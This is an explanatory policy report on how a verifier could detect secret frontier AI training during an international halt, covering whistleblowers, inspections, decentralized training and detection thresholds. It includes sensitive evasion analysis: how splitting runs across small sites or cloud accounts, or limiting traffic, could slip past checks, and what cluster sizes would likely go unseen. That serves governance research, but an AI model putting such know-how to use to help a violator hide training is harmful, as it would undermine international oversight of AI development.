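Many of the people in the table would know only part of what was happening. An electrician might know that a warehouse had an unusually large power supply, and a buyer might know how many chips arrived. Automation could also shrink the research team, though Baker and colleagues expect managers, builders and maintenance staff to remain even if AI systems do all the engineering. They suggest training such systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Violators would then need someone to remove that behavior, and that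 person would be another potential witness.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A potential whistleblower needs a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues note that encrypted messaging doesn't protect someone who works under cameras or on a compromised computer. They propose that the verifier secure a building near the workplace, and that the state regularly send relevant employees there for visits of equal length. The employer then couldn't tell from the visits who had reported something. The verifier could also show employees the declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who knew of 3,000 chips at a site that had declared 2,000 could report the discrepancy without knowing what the extra chips were for.

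These visits reach only people on the verifier's list, and a state wouldn't send the staff of a secret site. The verifier could still invite people from chip suppliers, electrical contractors and declared AI companies, some of whom might have noticed signs of a secret project or had a colleague leave to join it. To hear from everyone else, the verifier needs channels that anyone can use, including the anonymous ones Scher recommends.

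Whistleblowers also need protection after they report. According to Scher and colleagues, nothing in the NPT or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants from their own government. Their draft agreement would cancel nondisclosure agreements that prevent reporting, ban retaliation against informants and their families, and have member states offer them asylum. A 1949 American law is a precedent for this kind of asylum, since it lets the country admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. But asylum only helps informants who can leave their country, and the government they are reporting controls the border.

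Rewards might persuade some people to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Each received 10–30% of the fines their information helped produce. Money can also encourage false reports, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone independently confirms the claim. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option, but warn that governments may see them as bribing people to betray their country.

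Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody wants to report it. Inspectors might ask several engineers separately what they worked on in a given month and compare the answers. Both sides could agree on the questions beforehand to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues want to keep employers from seeing how an employee responds to a declaration, while Scher and colleagues would allow the researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An official in the room could stop inspectors from bullying a witness, but would make it harder for the witness to confess.

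Better lie detection would help, and Scher proposes funding research on it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because of the potential for abuse. A government with a reliable lie detector could also use it on dissidents.

### Intelligence, money and careers

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the suspected state's permission. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, from spies to formal interviews, as highly feasible within a year. That rating covers how soon a verifier could start using them, not how often they would find a hidden project. Scher and Thiergart also suggest aiming electronic surveillance at AI developers, data centers and chipmakers.

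Sharing the results is difficult because detailed evidence can expose the source, but other governments may doubt an accusation made without such evidence. Under the MIRI draft, a central body would receive intelligence in confidence, while the United States and China would keep running their own verification. Baker and colleagues think that states with weaker agencies could trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States. This would fail if the two powers overlooked each other's violations.

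Scher also proposes using financial records to detect chip rentals and hiring. At the prices paid for Abilene, 1,000 H100e cost about $30 million. If a private company sent that much to a hardware broker and declared no new chips, there would be good reason to investigate. Investigators would need legal access to bank records, often in several countries. Financial records are better for exposing companies than states, because a government can pay for its own project from a secret budget.

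The verifier can also look for changes in where AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the people critical to frontier development number in the hundreds. Suppose 10% of the 5,000 leave their jobs in a normal year. A verifier could plausibly trace all 500, and if 50 had joined a hidden project, they would make up a tenth of the departures. But a halt would put many researchers out of work at once, so the verifier would have far more departures to trace just when a secret project might be recruiting. A state could also train people who had never appeared on any list.

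The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work and in touch with colleagues abroad. A similar program for AI researchers would make them less tempted to join a secret project and make it easier to notice if any disappeared. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. These might deter researchers from accepting a real offer, but would help less against a government that staffed a project from its own laboratories.

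### Large programs that stayed secret

A large staff doesn't guarantee that a secret project will become public. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The public learned of the project only when the United States used the bomb. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking center, by early 1945, but their main achievement stayed secret until the 1970s. However, Soviet intelligence had sources inside the Manhattan Project, so a project hidden from the public may still be known to a rival.

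The Soviet biological weapons program is a closer parallel to a hidden training project, because it violated a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on such weapons, which took effect in 1975, but ran a program that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions abroad, but Western governments understood the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

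In a simple model, which uses the same formula as the random chip checks at declared sites, the chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on how willing each person is to talk. If each of 300 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 95%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 26%. The Soviet program suggests that the individual chance can be far lower. If 30,000 people worked on it for 14 years before the first senior defector, that is one such defection in 420,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance that someone would expose a 300-person project within a year is less than 0.1%.

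That figure is probably too pessimistic for a halt with a serious whistleblower program. Soviet scientists could rarely leave the country, and no inspectors offered them private meetings. But the model's assumption of independence is too optimistic, because a government would choose people who shared its aims and would watch them closely. People's willingness to talk could vary so much that good protection for informants may matter more than whether the staff numbers 100 or 300.

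### How the layers cover for one another

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so a verifier would not rely on informants alone. The three technical layers are security features in chips, taps on network connections, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so the others could still do so if one failed.

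The human layers also protect the technical ones, because defeating a technical check usually takes more people, any of whom could report it. For example, someone might alter a chip's design to weaken its security features. A person with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about such a change, since it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

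This argument is stronger for declared sites than for hidden ones. An undeclared cluster will have no network tap or trusted meter, and older chips may lack the necessary security features. That leaves the verifier mainly with the human layers and supplementary methods such as satellite images, which Baker and colleagues think a violator could evade. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies together, so counting these as separate chances of detection would make the verifier overconfident.

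Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs could still work if a violator spread its computing over many small clusters. Such clusters are harder to find with satellites and inspections, but dividing the chips among ten buildings doesn't make the research team smaller, and it adds places to guard and maintain. If each building has two guard posts, ten buildings need about 100 guards, compared with 10 for a single building. Most of the extra people would know little about the project, so the number of useful witnesses would grow more slowly than the staff.

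### The objection that states would simply cheat

Scher and colleagues argue that intelligence services would most likely notice a large secret effort involving many researchers and chips. This is their reply to critics of a worldwide halt, who often object that a powerful state would sign the agreement and then secretly break it. Their draft also aims to deter violations by threatening closer monitoring, the loss of the violator's chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, other states could sabotage or bomb the facilities. They add that if nobody can control superintelligence, no state can win a race to build it, so a state would gain nothing by cheating.

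The severity of the punishment has to make up for any weakness in detection. If a government gains G when it cheats undetected and loses P when caught, and the chance of detection is d, cheating has no expected benefit when

P > G × (1 − d) / d

To deter a violation, the penalty must exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and must be more than nine times the gain if the chance is 10%.

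The reply is least convincing for a government that thinks it could control superintelligence, because it would expect an enormous gain from building it. Threatening to bomb a nuclear-armed state may not be credible either. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers using common hardware might escape notice, and that intelligence services may be unable to see inside a rival's military facilities. Their draft therefore also relies on whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

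### How a challenge inspection would work

The draft's challenge inspections follow those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable and the on-site rules.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
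|---|---|---|
| Approval | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | The council must approve it by consensus |
| Access | At most 108 hours after inspectors enter the country, with at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Inspectors | Nobody from the accusing or the accused state | Both states must approve the team |
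| Traffic leaving the site | Inspectors may check vehicles, but not people or private cars | Officials may check people and vehicles |

Suppose a whistleblower reports 2,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, and electricity records show a steady 2 MW load there. The accusing state could first ask for an explanation, which the other state would have to give within 10 days under the convention or five under the MIRI draft. The convention also allows the accuser to request an inspection immediately. The request must identify the site, the rule the other state may have broken, and the reasons for suspicion.

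The approval rule in the MIRI draft is a serious weakness because the United States and China both sit on the council, and each could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the convention, neither the accuser nor the accused votes, and the inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. Copying this rule in an AI agreement would make inspections much harder for a powerful member to obstruct, but it might also make the United States and China less willing to join.

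Speed matters more for chips than for chemicals, because chips leave no residue to sample once they are removed. With the shortest notice, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 120 hours between the warning and access to the site, so monitoring the exits is essential. Under the convention, the state has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to start recording vehicles leaving the site. The MIRI draft lets officials watch the site as soon as the council orders the inspection.

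Once inside, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, and examine the power and cooling equipment. Under the MIRI draft, having more than 16 H100e outside a declared site is a violation, so the inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been computing. If the room were empty, they could ask why a warehouse needed a 2 MW power connection, and interview the staff. If somebody had erased the records, they might not be able to tell what had run there.

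Under the convention, the host may protect secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. An AI agreement would have to change these rules, since a covered computer could be what the inspectors came to find. The host might keep the screens off but uncover enough of each machine for an inspector to identify its processors.

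Refusing an inspection is evidence of a violation, but not proof. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a breach and presuming that the state has something to hide. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of containing a hidden cluster, and that a state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time if the cluster existed and 20% of the time if it didn't, to protect military secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of a hidden cluster to 33%. That would justify more monitoring or a demand for other evidence, but not an airstrike.

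The MIRI draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, although the council can change this limit. If a satellite search flagged 100 buildings in one country, inspecting them all would take five years. The verifier would need meter records, chip accounts or a good informant to shorten the list before it asked for a visit.

### False accusations and spying

A state might request inspections to embarrass a rival or disrupt its work. Under the convention, members are to avoid unfounded requests. The convention's council reviews each inspection afterwards and, if the accuser abused its right to request one, considers whether to make it pay some of the costs. A request can be made in good faith even if the inspection finds nothing, since the accuser may have had good evidence that turned out to have an innocent explanation.

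So far, excessive caution looks like the bigger problem. In the convention's first two decades, no state requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018. Instead, they bombed Syrian sites a week later. If governments won't request inspections over chemical weapons, an AI agreement might need to make some visits routine so that they aren't seen as public accusations.

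The fear that inspections will be used for spying has some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection commission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A data center could be at least as attractive a target, because the same chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley warns that monitoring could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Future AI systems might also extract secrets from inspection data that looked harmless when collected.

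Daley recommends designing inspections so that the host can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. This would limit what a visit reveals, but it can't stop another state from combining the results with its own intelligence. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the central body must share everything it receives with the United States and China. Any other country that opened a military base to inspectors would have to assume that both powers would read the findings.

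## Runs spread over many small sites

Images, meter readings and inspections help the verifier find a building. But a violator could divide its chips among many buildings, each too small to attract attention, and train one model across all of them over ordinary long-distance links. This method, called decentralized training, has improved quickly, though its largest runs are still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs.

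### Why training usually happens in one place

Developers normally give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. At each step, every group computes its own list of proposed changes to the parameters. The groups then exchange and average these lists so that all the copies stay identical. Each list is about as large as the model, so modern data centers use links of 400 Gbit/s or more.

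Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 Mbit/s. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange of data between sites would take about eight days. Training takes roughly 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last 5,000 years.

Researchers have found two ways to remove most of this traffic. DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before averaging, which cuts the number of exchanges up to 500-fold. Sites can also compress each exchange by sending only the most important changes, rounded, and holding back the rest for later. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that one recent run compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss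 of quality. Together, these savings would cut the 5,000 years to about 25 days, although nobody has shown that both hold at once for a model that large.

Copies that train separately also diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

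*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured how slow links affected the training of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight workers. When the workers exchanged updates every 100 steps over 100 Mbit/s links, their chips were busy only 36% of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps raised this to 74%, but the model became clearly worse at predicting text. The original DiLoCo experiments found only a small drop in quality at 500 steps, so the size of the drop seems to depend a lot on the setup.

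### The largest runs so far

The largest decentralized training run reported so far is probably the one that produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin and colleagues (2026) describe it as the largest decentralized run in both computing and model size. Rahman puts its total computing at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's range for earlier runs goes up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so an earlier run may have used about as much computing.

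Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, claims the title for a later run because its model has 100 billion parameters. But the developers stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 700 times less than Covenant-72B used. The run was a test of the system and didn't produce a finished model. Its 48 chips, spread over five American data centers, trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place, which suggests that the links between sites need not slow training very much.

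Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and the largest runs have probably grown several-fold since Grok 4. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. That reasoning applies less to a state, which might already own the chips and only need to spread them out.

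The comparison with the frontier also matters less if a halt sets a low compute limit. The decentralized training run for Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training.

### Large data centers linked over long distances

Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish training across several clusters from training on many volunteers' computers, and say that policy debates often confuse the two. Large companies are mainly interested in the first kind because it lets them draw power from several places at once.

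Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case in which a run is spread over 23 data centers beside existing American gas plants, drawing 10 GW in total and joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. The sites would exchange updates after every step, about once every five seconds. Keeping each exchange under a quarter of a second would require a connection between neighboring sites with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by five days at most.

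Such a network would be easy to find, since even its smallest site would draw about 300 MW. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because a network adds points of failure and requires permits in several states. The study matters to a verifier mainly because it shows that a company could get around a limit on the size of a single site by linking several sites. If a halt allows clusters up to a certain size, the verifier also has to check what each cluster is connected to.

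Training smaller models may not require dedicated fiber. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, a speed that existing connections between data centers can often provide. The model performed as well as one trained conventionally.

### What smaller sites do to the search

Splitting a cluster across many sites weakens the signals at each site roughly in proportion to the site's size. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 180 days needs about 1,600 H100e, which draw 1.6 MW if they are all in one building. At 16 H100e per site, the same chips would be spread over 100 sites, each drawing 16 kW, or about as much as 15 American homes. A search of satellite images or electricity records would almost certainly miss such a site.

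But splitting the chips across 100 sites also gives the verifier 100 chances to find one. If it had a 1% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With a 0.1% chance per site, that falls to 10%. So splitting the chips helps the violator only if it makes each site much harder to find. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because a method that misses one small site is likely to miss others like it.

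More sites also need more staff, any of whom might reveal the run. At the interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a run on 1,600 chips would be interrupted unexpectedly about 140 times in 180 days. A small on-site team could handle these interruptions in one building, but with 100 sites the technicians would have to travel, and more of them would know that the sites were connected.

A verifier who finds one site may be able to trace the rest through purchase records, staff or network connections. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time rather than raiding them one by one, because newer methods let training continue when some sites drop out.

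### MIRI's simulation of its own draft

The MIRI draft requires owners to register any "covered chip cluster" with more than 16 H100e. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between their servers totaling more than 25 Gbit/s, or work on a job together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere.

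The definition therefore already covered decentralized training, but enforcing it is harder. An inspector who found 16 chips in an office would have to prove that those chips were working with chips somewhere else. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out how much training someone could do on sites below the limit. MIRI summarized the results in April 2026, and the full report followed in May.

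The simulator starts with the operations that all the chips perform and makes two deductions:

equivalent FLOP in one cluster = FLOP performed × η

quality-adjusted FLOP = equivalent FLOP in one cluster × χ

Here η covers the losses from exchanging updates less often, compressing them, and averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart, which is usually the largest loss. The factor χ accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal for that much computing.

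The table gives the cheapest arrangements the simulator found for runs of about two years over 100 Mbit/s connections. No one has done a decentralized run close in size to the larger ones.

| Equivalent FLOP in one cluster | Sites | Total H100e | η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 540 | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
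| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 9,900 | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,000 | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

In the last row, η recovers because the simulator switches to splitting each copy of the model across sites. The quality adjustment is still severe. After spending $3.8 billion, the violator would have a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster. Rahman thinks this adjustment is too harsh in milder cases, because developers often choose a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

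The two-year duration also matters. Rahman writes that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant limits by wide margins, but the two sites in the first row would perform only about 3 × 10^23 operations in 180 days.

The simulator is probably most reliable for the smaller runs. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the largest simulated runs use up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious assumptions about dividing the model, quality-adjusted computing at 2,000 sites falls by 49%. The Covenant-72B run supports the simulator at medium scale, but it isn't a fully independent test because Rahman also used it to update the compression setting.

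### The memory limit

MIRI responded by adding a second limit to the definition. A cluster would also be covered if it had more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a much larger model while staying below 16 H100e. Under the new limit, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site shrinks from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

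MIRI's April post claims that this nearly doubles the violator's cost and requires five times as many sites. The May report keeps the fivefold figure, for a model of equal quality, but puts the cost increase at roughly 50% for a 10^25 FLOP run. The post mentions tens of thousands of sites, while the report describes hundreds or thousands. Rahman expects the limit to affect few ordinary users, since a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory.

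The memory limit does little at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the simulator's cheapest way to exceed 10^24 FLOP uses only two sites, and both already comply with the memory limit. Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters if a memory limit isn't enough, but points out that this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive.

### Jobs divided among cloud providers

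A developer can also divide a run without owning any hidden sites, by renting chips through several cloud accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. Splitting a run this way matters under both kinds of halt, because each provider might see only a permitted job.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to put the pieces together. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share basic records with each other or a regulator. The method has two stages:

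1. Each provider compares a job's total operations, its speed and the traffic between its servers with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all of them counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one counts as possible training.
2. The verifier adds up each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged enough data. If the total exceeds the legal limit, someone investigates.

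The threshold for a single job has to be well below the legal limit, or the pieces of a split run would never be counted. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. They argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, so a job large enough to matter will still exceed the thresholds.

They note that the method fails when jobs run at the same time but exchange almost no data. They consider this unlikely for frontier models, since even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a noticeable amount. But the experiments they cite used only four servers, and Covenant-72B has since shown that low-traffic methods work at a much larger scale.

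Their argument rests on assumptions, and they haven't tested the method on real cloud records. The method also suits high limits better than low ones. If the legal limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same hundredfold margin would put the threshold for a single job at 10^22 FLOP. Two H100e can reach that in less than six months, so the verifier would have to examine a great many ordinary customers. Dozens of smaller cloud companies could also host such jobs, so the verifier could no longer assume there are fewer than ten providers to watch.

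### Limiting traffic at watched sites

At a declared site that may only run inference, the verifier could limit how fast the servers communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried this on two servers with four chips in total. Ordinary training sent 2–3 GB per second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 KB per second, and image generation peaked at around 700 KB per second. A limit of 1 MB per second would allow all the inference they tested while making large training runs impractically slow.

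They also tried DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150–200 MB per second, which set off the alarm. A limit of 1 MB per second is 8 Mbit/s, slightly below the slowest connection in Rahman's simulations. In those simulations, reaching 10^25 FLOP took about 3,000 sites and $2.8 billion with 10 Mbit/s links, compared with 34 sites and $31 million with 100 Mbit/s links.

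This was a small prototype, and its monitoring software ran on machines that the operator controlled, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings. The limit can't prevent training that fits inside one group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning may weaken the method.

The concern is that RL needs little communication, so watched sites could support a small hidden one. Several proposed remedies would make this harder:

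- The operator proves that declared work fills nearly all of the chips' memory or computing time, which leaves little room for anything else.
- The verifier has the chips' memory erased often and reloads only approved models.
- The verifier re-runs samples of the declared work with a smaller tolerance for differences, so that fewer undeclared results can get out.

These would need to be highly precise and are still at the research stage. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's proposals recommends developing tamper-resistant chips ahead of time, because better decentralized training methods will keep weakening indirect checks such as traffic limits. In one design, a small secure computer attached to each AI chip would record what the chip did.

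### Which remedies work against a state

Rahman rated how well the main countermeasures would work against private groups and against states, and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his judgments and don't come from the simulator.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
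| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Internet providers can see how much data a customer sends, but encryption usually hides the content. Rahman's simulated sites could together exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 Mbit/s each, below the average American upload speed. Capping everyone's connection far below that would be politically unrealistic. Barnett also suggests asking providers to look for suspicious patterns, but accepts that a competent adversary might avoid detection. He mentions intelligence agencies as an alternative.

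*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports Mueller's more general objection that controlling AI computing is unrealistic because it would require total control of distributed computing. That seems too strong for a halt aimed at specialized chips, which a registry could track. But owners can mix older, untracked chips with newer ones in the same run.

None of Rahman's ratings against states is higher than medium. Chip accounting is probably the best defense against the larger runs, because decentralized training wastes computing and so needs more chips. The 75,000 H100e in the largest simulated run would be about 0.2% of the world's stock, if the stock has roughly doubled since the end of 2025. Accounts accurate to 0.1% could reveal a gap of that size, but not the 540 chips that a run of 10^25 FLOP needs in the simulator.

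## How small a hidden frontier run could be

A verifier has to plan for the largest cluster that all its methods together might miss. Published estimates put the size of that cluster at about 10,000 H100e if the owner doesn't try to hide it. If the owner does try, the estimates don't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, which would be enough to train a model comparable to the best of 2025.

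### What each method finds at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten rated four groups of methods at four cluster sizes. In the table, "people and documents" covers whistleblowers, spies, interviews, building permits and sales records.

| Method | Owner trying to hide the site? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing from the host state |
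| Satellites | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Nothing from the host state |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Access to the airspace |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails | The utility's cooperation |
| Electricity records | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails | The utility's cooperation |
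| People and documents | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Depends on the source |

If the owner is trying to hide the site, all three physical methods fail at 10,000 H100e and only partly work at 100,000. People and documents might still reveal such a site, but how often depends largely on intelligence agencies, whose abilities are hard to judge from public information.

These ratings are closer to informed judgment than to measurement. The 10,000 figure is based on one open study, Clymer's classifier test, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the effects of active concealment as very uncertain. A verifier could reasonably treat 10,000 H100e as the limit for careless owners, but has no comparably firm number for careful ones.

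Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

Two methods are not in the table. One is to intercept a site's network traffic, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and the traffic that leaves is modest and irregular. The other is to measure vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions. The sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. These sensors would help most with underground sites, which cameras can't see into.

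Satellites and meters detect power use and cooling, so the detection limit is a building that draws about 10 MW. At the efficiency of the newest large sites, that could support about 12,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

### What a cluster at the limit could train

The next table converts these sizes into training runs, again at 40% of peak speed. The last two columns estimate how far the resulting model would lag behind the best one if the hidden team knew all of today's methods.

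| Cluster | FLOP in 180 days | FLOP in two years | Lag if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Lag if they improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 6 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 39 months | 27 months |
| 1,000 H100e | 6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 29 months | 20 months |
| 10,000 H100e | 6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 18 months | 13 months |
| 100,000 H100e | 6 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8 months | 6 months |

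The lags are for 180-day runs and come from a simple formula:

lag in years = ln(largest run / hidden run) / ln(5 × a)

The 5 is the yearly growth in the computing used for frontier runs, and a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. The figure for the largest run, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is the uncertain trend estimate for November 2026 given earlier.

Existing models give some idea of what these runs could produce. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it presented as competitive with the best models of mid-2024. A 180-day run on 10,000 H100e would use more than that and reach the lower part of Epoch AI's speculative range for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. A run on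 100,000 H100e would slightly exceed the estimate for Grok 4, one of the strongest models of summer 2025.

Better algorithms should let a developer train a better model today with the same amount of computing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each operation would have become about four times as effective between July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, and November 2026. At tenfold a year, it would have become about 22 times as effective. At these rates, 10,000 H100e could now do the equivalent of 0.5 to 2.5 times Grok 4's training run. A cluster at the limit for careless owners may therefore be enough to train a model that matches one at the frontier 16 months ago.

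Runs of this size were also becoming more common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The later a halt begins, the more people will know how to carry out such a run.

China's AI companies offer a rough test of the lag formula. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. For a sixteenfold difference, the formula predicts a lag of 12 months at threefold progress and about eight and a half months at tenfold progress.

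The real gap is smaller than either prediction. One reason may be that a country's total computing power poorly predicts the size of its largest run. 80,000 Hours also argues that China could not keep up without American help. A hidden project might get less of that help after a halt, but it could still study every model and paper published beforehand. The lags in the table could therefore be overestimates for a well-informed team.

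They could also be too short, because they assume that the cluster spends all its time on one successful run. If a whole program uses four to ten times as much compute as its final run, as the company budgets discussed earlier suggest, 180 days on 10,000 H100e would leave only 6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the final run. In two years, the project could run its experiments and complete a final run of 2.5 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

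The length of a run also affects which of the proposed bans a verifier could enforce. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in 180 days takes about 162,000 H100e, more than any cluster in Koopmanschap and Barten's uncertain range. Over two years it takes about 40,000, well inside that range. A ban at 10^25 FLOP is much harder to verify, since 1,600 H100e can reach it in 180 days and 400 can reach it in two years. A verifier can't enforce a ban that low by searching for buildings, and would have to depend on chip accounts and informants.

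### How much several methods add

A verifier can make up for weak methods by using several of them. If the methods are independent, so that one method's failure says nothing about whether another will fail, the chance that at least one finds the site is

1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

where each d is the chance that one method succeeds. Four methods that each succeed 30% of the time would together find the site 76% of the time. Reaching the 90% confidence that Baker and colleagues suggest would take seven such methods, or four that each succeed 44% of the time.

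In the opposite case, all four methods succeed or fail on the same sites. The verifier then has a 30% chance of finding the site, however many methods it uses.

A careful owner will try to weaken every signal at once, so satellite images and electricity records will tend to fail together even though the physics behind them is unrelated. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent because a building that looks ordinary may still use an odd amount of power. Their argument is good for the signals themselves but weaker as an account of how the owner will behave.

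Suppose half of all hidden projects are careful and half are careless. Each method has a 5% chance of finding a careful project and a 55% chance of finding a careless one, so the average is still 30% per method. The table compares this case with the two extremes for a verifier who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden cluster exists.

| How the four methods are related | Chance of finding a cluster that exists | Probability of a hidden cluster after finding nothing |
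|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76% | 6% |
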